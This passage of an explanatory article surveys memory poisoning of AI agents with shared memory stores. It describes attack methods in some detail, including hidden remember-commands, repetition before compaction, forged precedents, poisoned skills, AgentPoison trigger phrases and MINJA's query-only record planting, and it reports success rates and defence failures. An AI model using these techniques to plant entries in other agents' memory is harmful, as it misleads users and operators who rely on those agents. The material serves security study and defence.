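# Memory poisoning in shared agent memory: how planted false facts come to be treated as an agent's own knowledge

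## What an agent's memory is and what it means to poison it

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents in which someone plants a false or harmful entry in the store where an agent keeps information between sessions. The entry then influences what the agent does, often long after the session in which it was planted. Developers increasingly let several agents read from and write to the same store, where one false entry can mislead agents that had no contact with its source.

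### Agents and the context window

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. At each turn, the model reads the task and the latest results and produces either an answer or a call to a tool. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next turn. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the agent's action as a = π(o, m, Q), meaning that it depends on what the agent currently observes (o), what it has retrieved from memory (m) and the task (Q). Poisoned memory enters through m, so the task and the observation can both be ordinary.

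A model's context window is the text it can see at one moment. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents, tool results and retrieved memories as a single text. The window has a fixed size and lasts only as long as the session. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so the model keeps nothing from a session once it closes. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) say in *MemoryDojo* that this is why long-running agents need a memory system to condense earlier work and carry it over.

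Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that ever larger context windows do not remove the need for such systems. A larger window improves recall within a session, but it does not retain anything for the next one or pass anything to another agent. To do either, developers need a store outside the model.

### The memory system

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory as three components, (S, W, R). S is the store. W is the write function, which turns part of the current context into a change to the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. The agents tested by Yang and colleagues use memory in the same way. Before each session, the system retrieves entries that match the new request and puts them into a fresh context window.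 After the session, it writes a record of the session to the store. An entry can therefore affect any later session, but not the one it records.

Many systems also revise their stored memories. Hu and colleagues list merging duplicate entries, resolving conflicts and discarding entries that seem to be of little use. As a result, an agent may retrieve a sentence that nobody wrote in that form.

Dash and colleagues distinguish three kinds of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory records past actions and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for processing a refund, which the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They regard procedural memory as the more damaging target because it directly governs what the agent does. *Plant, Persist,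 Trigger* (2026) supports this view. It tested attacks on session context, memory and reusable skills, and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall. Terms vary between authors. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a widely used scheme from cognitive psychology in which "semantic" memory corresponds roughly to factual memory, "episodic" to records of past events, and "working" to the contents of the context window.

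### Three agents and a refund rule

In this invented example, an online shop runs three customer-service agents that share one memory store. An intake agent reads incoming messages and attachments, a refunds agent approves and pays refunds, and a complaints agent answers customers who dispute a decision. The store correctly states that refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval. The intake agent then processes a document from outside the company that gives the threshold as 5,000 euros, and it saves that figure to the store. The store now holds both thresholds, and nothing in the false entry shows that an outsider supplied it.

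Suppose that a customer then asks for 1,200 euros back and the refunds agent looks up whether this needs approval. The store may hold thousands of entries, so the system has to choose a few. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, describes the usual method. An embedding model, which is separate from the model that runs the agent, converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things receive vectors that point in similar directions. The system does the same with the query and computes the cosine similarity between the query q and each entry d:

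cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The system places the k highest-scoring entries in the context window, a method called top-k retrieval.

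Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The refund query's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. This vector and those in the table are invented.

| Entry in the store | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval (planted) | (21, 20) | (63 + 80) / (5 × 29) = 0.99 |
| Refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval (true) | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
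| Refunds go back to the card the customer paid with | (15, 8) | (45 + 32) / (5 × 17) = 0.91 |
| The warehouse closes on public holidays | (12, −5) | (36 − 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.25 |

With k = 2, both rules enter the refunds agent's context window and contradict each other. With k = 1, only the planted rule does, and the agent pays out 1,200 euros without asking anyone. Slightly different vectors would have put the true rule first. The score ranks entries by relevance, without checking whether they match the company's actual policy.

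Current embedding models, the part of the system that selects memories, seem to barely distinguish 500 from 5,000. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used models on a closely related task. They wrote 1,000 financial questions that contain a threshold, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, and the test was whether the answer that met the condition scored closer to the question. The models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%, and did no better than chance with four-digit whole numbers. The test used synthetic sentences from a single domain, and some models did considerably better on small decimals and percentages. Even a model that handled numbers perfectly would not solve the problem, because it would still measure how well an entry fits the question,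 and a false rule can fit very well. Keyword matching and graph search, which some systems use instead of embeddings or alongside them, have the same limitation.

### Defining memory poisoning

Published definitions differ in what they require. In *Memory*, MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the technique as manipulating a model's memory so that changes persist into future chat sessions. Microsoft (2026) requires that an external actor inject "unauthorized instructions or 'facts'". *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) applies the term more narrowly, only when the agent later treats the attacker's information as authoritative in deciding what it is allowed to do. In its example, a help-desk agent reads in a log entry from a fraudulent address that a user is a verified administrator. The agent grants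 the user administrator rights, records the claim in memory, and relies on it to trust the user's requests in a later session.

Memory poisoning can be defined as causing an agent's long-term memory to store a false or harmful entry so that it influences later sessions. The entry must be in long-term memory, not just the current context window, and someone must intend it to have an effect later.

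The definition includes attempts that fail. According to Dash and colleagues, an attacker needs three things to happen: the agent writes to memory, it writes what the attacker wants, and a later session retrieves the entry and acts on it. Their formal definition nevertheless counts an attack as successful once the store contains the target content or a paraphrase of it. Yang and colleagues measure storage, retrieval and behaviour separately, and for behaviour they count only sessions after the one in which the poison arrived. A reported "success rate" may therefore refer to stored sentences in one study and harmful actions in another.

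### Neighbouring problems

The attack most similar to memory poisoning is prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them. The attack normally ends with the session, because the instructions only work while they are in the context window. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write to memory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every invoice from then on.

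Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, since an injected instruction is one common way to get an entry written to memory. They differ in whether anything survives the session. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, also treats persistence as central in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, in MITRE's catalogue, similarly separates additions to memory from manipulation of a single conversation thread. The distinction matters in practice because resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to the other. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* found leading agents vulnerable to attacks that work across requests, even where attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded against the same agents.

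Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. The effect ends up in the model's weights, where nobody can find and delete it. Memory poisoning, as Sharma notes, leaves no trace in the model. The false entry is in the memory store, so it remains if an operator replaces the model but keeps the store. An operator who finds the entry can in principle remove it, provided no agent has already copied it elsewhere.

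Retrieval from a fixed document collection, such as a company's indexed manuals, uses the same embeddings and top-k selection as retrieval from an agent's memory. An attacker can poison such a collection by planting a document in it, but someone has to add that document, and the collection does not change between updates. An agent, by contrast, adds to its own memory as it works. Sharma concludes that the path that makes memory useful also lets an adversary in. The two most rigorous defences for document collections that Sharma examines assume that the index is built before any queries arrive and that the number of corrupted documents among the results has a known limit. Neither assumption holds for a store to which an attacker can keep adding entries. Hu and colleagues caution, however, that the distinction has become less clear, because some document-retrieval systems now update themselves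 much as a memory does.

Finally, agents store false statements without any help from an attacker. *RGMem* (2025) describes a case in which a model extracted six "facts" from a conversation about a trip to London. Five were correct, but the sixth, that the user wanted a romantic weekend in Paris, had no basis in the conversation. Such errors are common enough that *HaluMem* (2025) provides a benchmark for locating them, with separate checks for whether a system invents something while extracting memories, fails to update an old memory, or answers a question incorrectly. Lin and colleagues report on an experiment that found a subtler error, in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had.

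The retrieval step treats a weekend the agent invented and a refund limit an attacker planted the same way. The cause still matters for prevention, because only an attacker adapts to a filter. A check limited to whether a trusted agent wrote the entry would stop some attackers but let through every false entry that a trusted agent wrote by mistake.

### Hard cases

A stored fact can become false without anyone poisoning the memory. If the shop raises its approval threshold from 500 to 800 euros and nobody updates the store, the old entry will mislead the agents, but this is a maintenance failure because no one put the entry there to mislead them. If a disgruntled employee later replaces the new rule with the old one, the same sentence counts as poisoning, because it is false when written and the employee intends it to have an effect.

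A sincere mistake also falls outside the definition. If a shift manager misremembers the threshold and tells the intake agent that it is 5,000 euros, the agent may save an entry that matches the planted one word for word. The two differ only in intent, which no memory system can read from a stored sentence. The definition still requires intent, even though this is awkward for engineers and it would be reasonable to call every harmful false entry poison. Without that requirement, "poisoning" would cover ordinary typing errors, and a measured rate of successful attacks would no longer show how exposed a system is to people who intend harm.

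A company might plant a flattering claim about itself that happens to be true. In a similar case, Microsoft found web links from 31 real companies that tried to make AI assistants remember each company as a trusted source. Microsoft's definition covers these entries even if the company deserved the trust, because no user had authorised them. Under the definition given above, the answer depends on what the entry does. A true statement that a firm has sold accounting software since 2009 is an unwanted write but probably harms nobody. An instruction to recommend that firm first tilts every later answer towards one seller without the user's knowledge, even if the software is excellent. Two investigators could disagree about whether that is "harmful". A definition based only on falsehood would avoid the disagreement, but it would also exclude the promotional entries Microsoft found wherever the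 praise was accurate.

### What sharing adds

When an agent's memory is private, the agent that stores a false entry is also the one it later misleads. MITRE assumes this arrangement in its description, which refers to a user-specific database. Dash and colleagues exclude memory shared by several users, which they treat as a stronger threat model, so their results describe a single agent and its own store.

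When agents share a memory store, different parties can write a false fact, store it, and act on it. In the refund example, an outsider writes the document, the intake agent stores the figure, and the refunds agent acts on it without ever having seen the document. The customer who receives 1,200 euros without approval may also have had no part in the poisoning. Sharma points out that where many users share one memory, a legitimate user can plant an entry through normal conversation, without breaking in, and the entry can then affect anyone whose question resembles it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) adds that an agent on the team may itself be malicious. It can write falsehoods into the store from the start, or behave well for a long time and begin only after it has built up trust.

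Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, build this separation into an experiment. Six agents, each with its own assigned sources, work for six rounds over one store, and another agent, the consumer, must answer a question using only that store. The store logs every write and retrieval, so the researchers can count a false entry's reach, which is the number of different agents that retrieve it. They define damage as the number of times the consumer reads from the store while a false entry is available there. Both figures measure exposure within a simulation, not real losses, but they show why the harm from an error grows with the size of the team. An entry in a private memory can reach at most one agent, while an entry in the shop's store can reach three, and more if the shop connects more agents, without any further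 action by the attacker.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes the danger to the trust that each agent places in the shared store. It argues, but does not measure, that corrupt entries can spread through the store faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain them. The argument fits the example, in which a check on the refunds agent would find nothing wrong with the customer's request.

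Poisoning can spread even between private memories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have separate memories and no direct channel between them, but whose users exchange reports and notes that the assistants read and write. An attack can move from one memory to the next through these files. It has to get past each assistant's write function separately, whereas in a shared store a single successful write reaches every reader.

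Sharing also makes the damage harder to trace. The record of the refunds agent's session contains a customer's request, a rule from the team's own memory and a payment. The outside document appears only in the record of another agent's session, possibly weeks earlier. An investigator who starts from the payment has no obvious reason to look there.

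## How a false fact gets written into memory

Before a false fact can enter an agent's memory, something must trigger a write and something must determine what the new entry contains. Dash and colleagues use these two factors to sort the ways current agents write to memory into four channels. In one, a command specifies what to store. In the other three, the model infers what is worth storing from what it has read or done.

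### The four write channels

The first channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. The instruction makes the agent write to memory and specifies what to write, and the agent stores it without further reasoning. A manager at the online shop uses this channel properly when she tells the intake agent to remember a new refund limit. An attacker can abuse it by putting a similar instruction in a document, because the agent may treat that instruction as if it came from its user.

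The second channel is a standing policy in the system prompt, the text that sets out an agent's role and rules. Developers often include a general rule about memory there, which may be little more than an instruction to save important information. Anything the agent reads can then trigger a write if the model decides that the text meets the rule. The intake agent can therefore store the false limit of 5,000 euros even if the outside document never mentions memory.

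Summarisation is the third channel. When the context window fills up or a session ends, many systems automatically condense what happened into a shorter record and save it, a step developers call compaction. The content of the record depends on the developer's summarising prompt and on what the model picks out as important. A summary of the intake agent's day might keep the refund limit and drop the name of the document that contained it.

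In the fourth channel, an agent saves what it did as a reusable procedure, or skill. Something in the task prompts it to consider this, such as an unfamiliar workflow, recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or success. The agent then judges whether the steps are worth keeping. If it has just handled a refund under the false limit and nothing went wrong, it may save a refund procedure that includes that limit.

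The same material can enter memory through different channels. If a manager asks the agent to write up a procedure, Dash and colleagues classify this as an explicit instruction, even though the result is a skill. A defence that blocks only commands hidden in documents therefore leaves three channels open.

Systems also differ in which program writes to memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants that call a memory tool themselves from those that rely on a separate memory manager. The manager observes the conversation and, after the assistant has answered, decides what to save. It could therefore store a suspicious claim that the assistant ignored in its answer.

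### Weaknesses in the model, the prompt and the architecture

Dash and colleagues attribute successful attacks to nine vulnerabilities, two of which are in the model itself. First, a language model has no structural boundary between instructions and data, so it can follow a sentence in an attachment if that sentence looks like a command. Second, the model cannot reliably identify the source of a statement when several sources share the context window, so it may give an outsider's claim the same weight as a colleague's.

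The prompts that developers write can also let false facts into memory. Rules about what to remember are usually vague, so what gets stored depends on how the model interprets them. Prompts for summarising a session rarely tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The remaining five concern the architecture, meaning the software around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write it and its storage.
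- Text from every source shares one context window, so any of it can influence what the agent writes.
- Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because the amount of text the agent reads determines when the window fills up.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- Some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. A harmful step can then become more firmly established with use, as later steps come to depend on it.

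These nine vulnerabilities overlap. Dash and colleagues describe the failure to inspect skills as the same fault as the failure to check other entries. Dividing the vulnerabilities into layers is still useful because it shows who could fix each one. An operator can tighten a vague memory rule without changing the model, but rewording a prompt can't give a language model a firm boundary between instructions and data.

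### Six classes of attack

The study groups attacks into six classes, according to the vulnerabilities they exploit. Three of these have a strong signal, meaning that the text contains a pattern that a filter could in principle recognise:

- *Explicit command insertion* hides an instruction to remember something in outside content.
- *Conditional command insertion* ties such an instruction to a routine reply that the user is likely to give later in the conversation.
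- *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim, in the same or different words, so that the model takes the repetition as a sign of importance when it summarises.

The other three have a weak signal, because their text looks like legitimate content:

- *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a false statement as ordinary information.
- *False precedent insertion* supplies a made-up record of a task that supposedly went well, which the agent may later imitate.
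- *Skill-procedure insertion* gets a harmful step into a task that the agent then saves as a skill.

The document with the false refund limit is an example of policy-conformant fact injection. The false fact can also be about the user, such as an invented preference. The attacker has to guess roughly what the agent saves to memory, but does not need to know the exact rule.

A filter that searches for hidden commands will find nothing in a forged policy document. The forgery may differ from the genuine policy by a single digit in a limit, so a reader could spot it only by knowing the real limit or who wrote the document.

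Researchers found early on that memory systems accept plain falsehoods. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023) tested a chatbot whose memory module was built to pick up personal statements. The researchers paired each of 15 false claims with each of 10 harmless personal remarks, which gave 150 messages. The module created a memory from every message, and for 76% of the messages that memory contained the false claim. When the module stored information about the user, it often stored the unrelated claim about the world with it.

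Once stored, a plain falsehood can do considerable damage. *ER-MIA* (2026) added fabricated memories that gave false answers to particular questions. One such entry per question lowered the overall F1 score, a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, by at least 40%. The experiment used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. It assumed that the attacker could already add entries, so it did not test how hard it is to get one stored.

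### How often the attacks succeed

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure both steps. It contains 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases. Each attack test has two sessions. In the first, the agent carries out an everyday task such as handling email or browsing the web, and reads text that contains the attack. The researchers then inspect its memory. In the second session, the agent receives a related request, and the researchers check whether its response reflects the planted entry.

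A separate language model judges both results and counts a paraphrase of the planted content as a match. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) also accepts reworded entries, because memory systems often shorten or rephrase what they save.

The average attack success rate, which here measures storage alone, was 50.46%. The retrieval success rate, despite its name, measures behaviour: 41.05% of successful writes influenced the agent in the later session. This rate excludes attacks that failed at the storage step, so estimating how often an attack works from start to finish requires multiplying the two rates.

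The benchmark covers two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. In the table below, each value in the "both steps" columns is the product of the two published rates. OpenClaw does not create skills from experience, so the last class does not apply to it.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then acted on | OpenClaw: both steps | HERMES: stored | HERMES: then acted on | HERMES: both steps |
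|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plain false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
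| Poisoned skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

The averages combine very different results for the two agents. Across the classes, about 5% of attacks succeeded at both steps on OpenClaw, compared with about 43% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute this to design choices, since both agents used the same model. HERMES has a more permissive rule about what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only if it runs a search for them.

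The two agents differed most in how often they stored plain false facts, at 8.33% for OpenClaw and 64.50% for HERMES. HERMES stored these facts more often than it obeyed explicit commands to remember something, possibly because the agents' instructions in the benchmark were to treat outside text as untrusted. That is a clear reason to refuse a command but a weaker reason to doubt a statement. Commands had more effect once stored, however, so they were still more effective across storage and use combined.

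These results come from a single model, and others may behave differently. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers supplied the outside text directly, with a label, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The write rates are still useful for judging an agent like the shop's intake agent. The second rate is harder to apply to a memory store with several users, which the study excludes, because a different agent, with its own instructions and way of searching, may retrieve the entry.

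### Defences built for prompt injection

Poisoned content often arrives in the same way as a prompt injection, but the four existing defences that Dash and colleagues tested all missed many attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters as a guard, did best. It detected 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless cases. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, had even fewer false alarms but detected only 38.33% of the attacks. CommandSans detected 52.33% and wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless cases. DataFilter detected only 23% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 53.33% of the harmless cases.

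All four tools were worse at detecting attacks with a weak signal. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 84.44% for strong signals to 42.50% for weak ones, and its overall rate dropped to 61.60% when it was adapted to memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because these tools look for malicious instructions and a plain false fact contains none. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) also reports that defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

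One result fits this conclusion less well. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection rate for weak-signal attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, so unsuitable training data seems to account for part of the original gap. The retrained version still missed more than half of these attacks, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%.

### What the attacker needs

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts memory poisoning by whether the attacker reaches the memory directly, through queries and files, through outside content that the agent reads, or through other agents. Research has moved towards studying attackers with less and less access, which makes the threat relevant to more systems.

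*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows the embedding model and can insert entries directly into the store. Direct insertion is plausible if an outside company hosts the memory or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit. The attacker uses the embedding model to find a trigger phrase that gives any user request containing it a vector close to the planted entries and far from the legitimate ones. Requests without the phrase retrieve normal entries, so the agent appears to work properly.

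The researchers tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent. On average, the agents retrieved only planted entries in 81.2% of tests, and the attack achieved its final effect in 62.6%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only 0.74%. The attack needed just 20 planted entries among about 23,000 for the driving agent and 2 among roughly 700 for the health-record agent. Trigger phrases tuned for one embedding model also worked on others, including one that the researchers could use only through its public interface. A serious restriction is that the attack works only when someone else's request contains the trigger phrase.

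*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access and for a trigger phrase. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and read its answers. The attack requires all users to share one memory, a setup Dong and colleagues describe as common because the agent benefits from a wide range of past cases.

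MINJA exploits some agents that learn from their own records. After each task, the agent stores the question and the reasoning it used. When a similar question comes up, it retrieves several of these records to use as worked examples. The attacker tries to make the agent store an ordinary question about one patient alongside reasoning that looks up another patient. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may then receive the second patient's prescriptions.

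The attacker cannot write such a record, so the agent has to produce it. The attacker asks about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the data are now under the second patient's name. The agent accepts the explanation, reasons from it and stores the result. The attacker then shortens the explanation over a series of questions until it is gone. By then the agent has its own earlier records to imitate, and it keeps substituting the second patient for the first. The final record is easy to retrieve because its question looks like any other user's.

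Dong and colleagues tested this on a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, with nine pairs of victim and substitute for each combination of agent, model and data. They mixed the attacker's questions with harmless ones from other users. The agents produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions, which the researchers count as successful storage. When other users later asked about the victim, 76.8% of the responses contained the false reasoning. That rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital data to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

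More recent attacks require even less access. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent and doesn't require the ability to read or edit the store. Pulipaka and colleagues assume an attacker who never interacts with the agent and only controls a document or web page that the user gives it. The attacker does not know what is in the memory and is absent from later conversations. Even so, the assistants stored the fabricated memory in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6.

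Those rates are for a well-prepared attack, in which Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find text that reliably caused a write to memory. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Of 200 attempts to plant memories that would change an assistant's actions, only 15 succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines another route, open to an attacker who already controls an agent on the team.

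### Small memories and idealised tests

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, object that MINJA's success rates come from idealised conditions. In the original experiments, the health-record agent started with four records and the other two agents with none. A system a hospital has used for years would hold far more legitimate records, which the agent could retrieve instead of the planted ones.

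When the attack was repeated on a health-record agent, it succeeded less often if the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, than if the memory started empty. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B. The result also depended on how many records the agent retrieved. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attack used four questions instead of two, it succeeded in 38% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% with Llama.

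Earlier work partly supports the objection. In 2024, Chen and colleagues noticed that almost every attack they tried did well against the same health-record agent when it had only its original four records, so they added about 700 more to make the test harder. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless questions from other users. On one set of hospital data, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 questions to 31.1% with 100. On a second set, and for the shopping agent, it stayed above 80%.

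However, the test by Sunil and colleagues was small. It used one pair of patients and at most four attack questions, while Dong and colleagues used 15 for their health-record agent. It also selected records by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This method favours questions with similar wording, whereas embeddings compare meaning.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. They may be right, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the size of the store, because retrieval returns only the few entries closest to the query. A planted record therefore only has to compete with legitimate records about the same subject. If nobody has asked about a patient before, a million records about other patients may offer little protection.

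### What happens after the write

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tracks a single piece of planted text through a long series of tasks. Its 155 task sequences each contain between 3 and 60 sessions and cover office work, travel, banking and team messaging. Of the 155 sequences, 93 cover one area each, and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after loading the memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations. In the standard test, the attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first session, and the attacker does nothing more.

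The researchers compared five memory systems that store information in different forms. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. Letta combines searchable archives with a small core memory that is always in the context window, and Memora links extracted facts to the original sessions. The table gives results with GPT-5.6-Luna for sequences within one area. The last column shows results for poison that another model rewrote over several rounds of trials to suit each memory system.

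| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, so differences in storage explain little of the variation in harm. Mem0 stored it less often, possibly because extracting facts from a session discards some of the attacker's text. Graphiti stored the text but often did not return it. In one banking run, its record of the session contained the poison word for word, but the facts it returned for a later query did not. Even when agents retrieved the poison, they acted on it only about a quarter of the time with four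 of the systems, and less often with Mem0.

These figures mainly concern harmful instructions, such as sending an email or transferring ten dollars to a certain account. They do not show how often an agent would rely on a plain false fact like the refund limit.

The ranking changed somewhat in tests with three other models, but Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks with all four. With GPT-5.4-mini, the tuned poison affected 48.66% of later tasks under Memora and 0.28% under Graphiti. Results for the same memory system could also vary widely between models.

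Copies of the poison built up over the sessions. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves an entry from the original write, from propagation, where it retrieves an entry that a later session created or changed. Among tasks that retrieved any poison, 18% to 40% retrieved entries from later sessions with the basic poison, depending on the system, and 37% to 63% did with the tuned version. An agent that follows a planted instruction leaves a record of doing so, which agents can retrieve in later sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries may make the instruction look like an established requirement.

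The experiment may understate this effect. To keep agents from copying old memories, the researchers excluded retrieved entries from the record that each session saves. A system that summarised everything in the context window, including retrieved entries, would probably create more copies.

The effect on behaviour, by contrast, generally did not grow. In the mixed sequences, the share of affected tasks fell over time for four of the five systems. Letta's share was still around 15% when more than 30 tasks had passed since the attack, which fits its use of a core memory visible in every session.

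Loading the memory with earlier conversations weakened the attack on every system, as Sunil and colleagues would predict. The share of affected tasks in the mixed sequences fell from 14.29% to zero for Letta and from 8.44% to 5.32% for Memora. A low share of affected tasks can still expose many users at some point. The poison affected at least one later task in 45.16% of Memora's runs with a full history.

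## How the source of a memory is lost

By the time an agent retrieves a planted entry, it usually can no longer see the document that supplied it. To trace the entry back, the agent would need its provenance, a record of where the entry came from and how the system derived it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, says this record should include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, any transformation such as summarising, a level of confidence and the history of later changes. For the false refund limit, the record would show that the intake agent took the figure from an outsider's attachment. Without such a record, according to the survey, a later check can examine only the surface content of the entry.

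### Provenance, truth, relevance, authority and integrity

Knowing where an entry came from does not establish whether it is true. If the shop's manager types 5,000 instead of 500, the memory store can record exactly who wrote the rule and when, but the rule is still wrong. An agent can also copy a correct delivery time from an anonymous forum post, even though that source gives no reason to believe it.

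A memory's relevance is also independent of its provenance. The planted rule ranked first for the refund query even though it had no source record, and the note about the warehouse's holidays could have a complete record and still be useless to the refunds agent.

Authority concerns what a source is entitled to decide. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a calendar tool, which can show that a time slot is free but not that the user intends to book it. Similarly, a supplier's email may be genuine and accurate about the supplier's own refund limit, but it cannot set the shop's. Provenance identifies the source, but the operator decides how much authority that source has, so the same source can count for more in one company than in another.

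An entry has integrity if it has not changed without permission since the system stored it. The planted refund limit therefore has integrity as long as it remains exactly as the intake agent saved it. A digital signature would prove that the figure has not changed, but not that it is true. If a software fault later alters a digit in the manager's rule, the rule loses its integrity even though the record of who wrote it is still correct.

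### From the document to the answer

The source of the refund limit can disappear at several stages between the outside document and the refunds agent's decision. The table shows an invented version of the text at each stage. Many systems skip some of these stages, but one is enough to lose the source.

| Stage | What the system holds | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An outsider's attachment: "We understand that refunds above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval" | Nothing yet |
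| Extraction | Refunds above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval | The sender and the words "we understand that" |
| Summarising | Handled refund queries. The approval limit is 5,000 euros | Any sign that the limit came from one message among many |
| Merging | Refund policy: manager's approval above 5,000 euros; money goes back to the customer's card | The separate origins of the two rules |
| Storage | The merged text and its vector | The source, unless the database has a field for it and something fills it in |
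| Context window | The merged text next to the agent's instructions and the customer's request | The boundary between company rules and an outsider's claim |

Extraction does some of the greatest damage because it rewrites the text. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a casual, tentative remark that a fictional employee called Alice had become an administrator. Across five phrasings of the remark, both products always stored a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A control system that saved each turn word for word kept the tentative wording. Kwon then ran Mem0 with four different extraction models, and each dropped the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings.

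A third product, Zep, which builds a graph of facts, handled uncertain claims better. When the remark said that someone was "probably" an administrator, Zep did not record this as a plain fact for any of 12 subjects. But it removed the speaker from all 12 attributed claims and turned 11 of 12 rumours into plain facts, although it kept the original turn alongside. These tests are small and use constructed conversations, so they show how the loss happens but not how common it is.

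Zhan and colleagues ran a larger test using 50 customer-service conversations from airlines, shops and telecoms companies. They wrote seven pairs of variants for each conversation, 350 pairs in all. In one version of each pair, the user states a claim directly, while in the other the same claim comes from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing systems, with seven current models. A judge model then checked whether the stored memory implied more authority than its source had.

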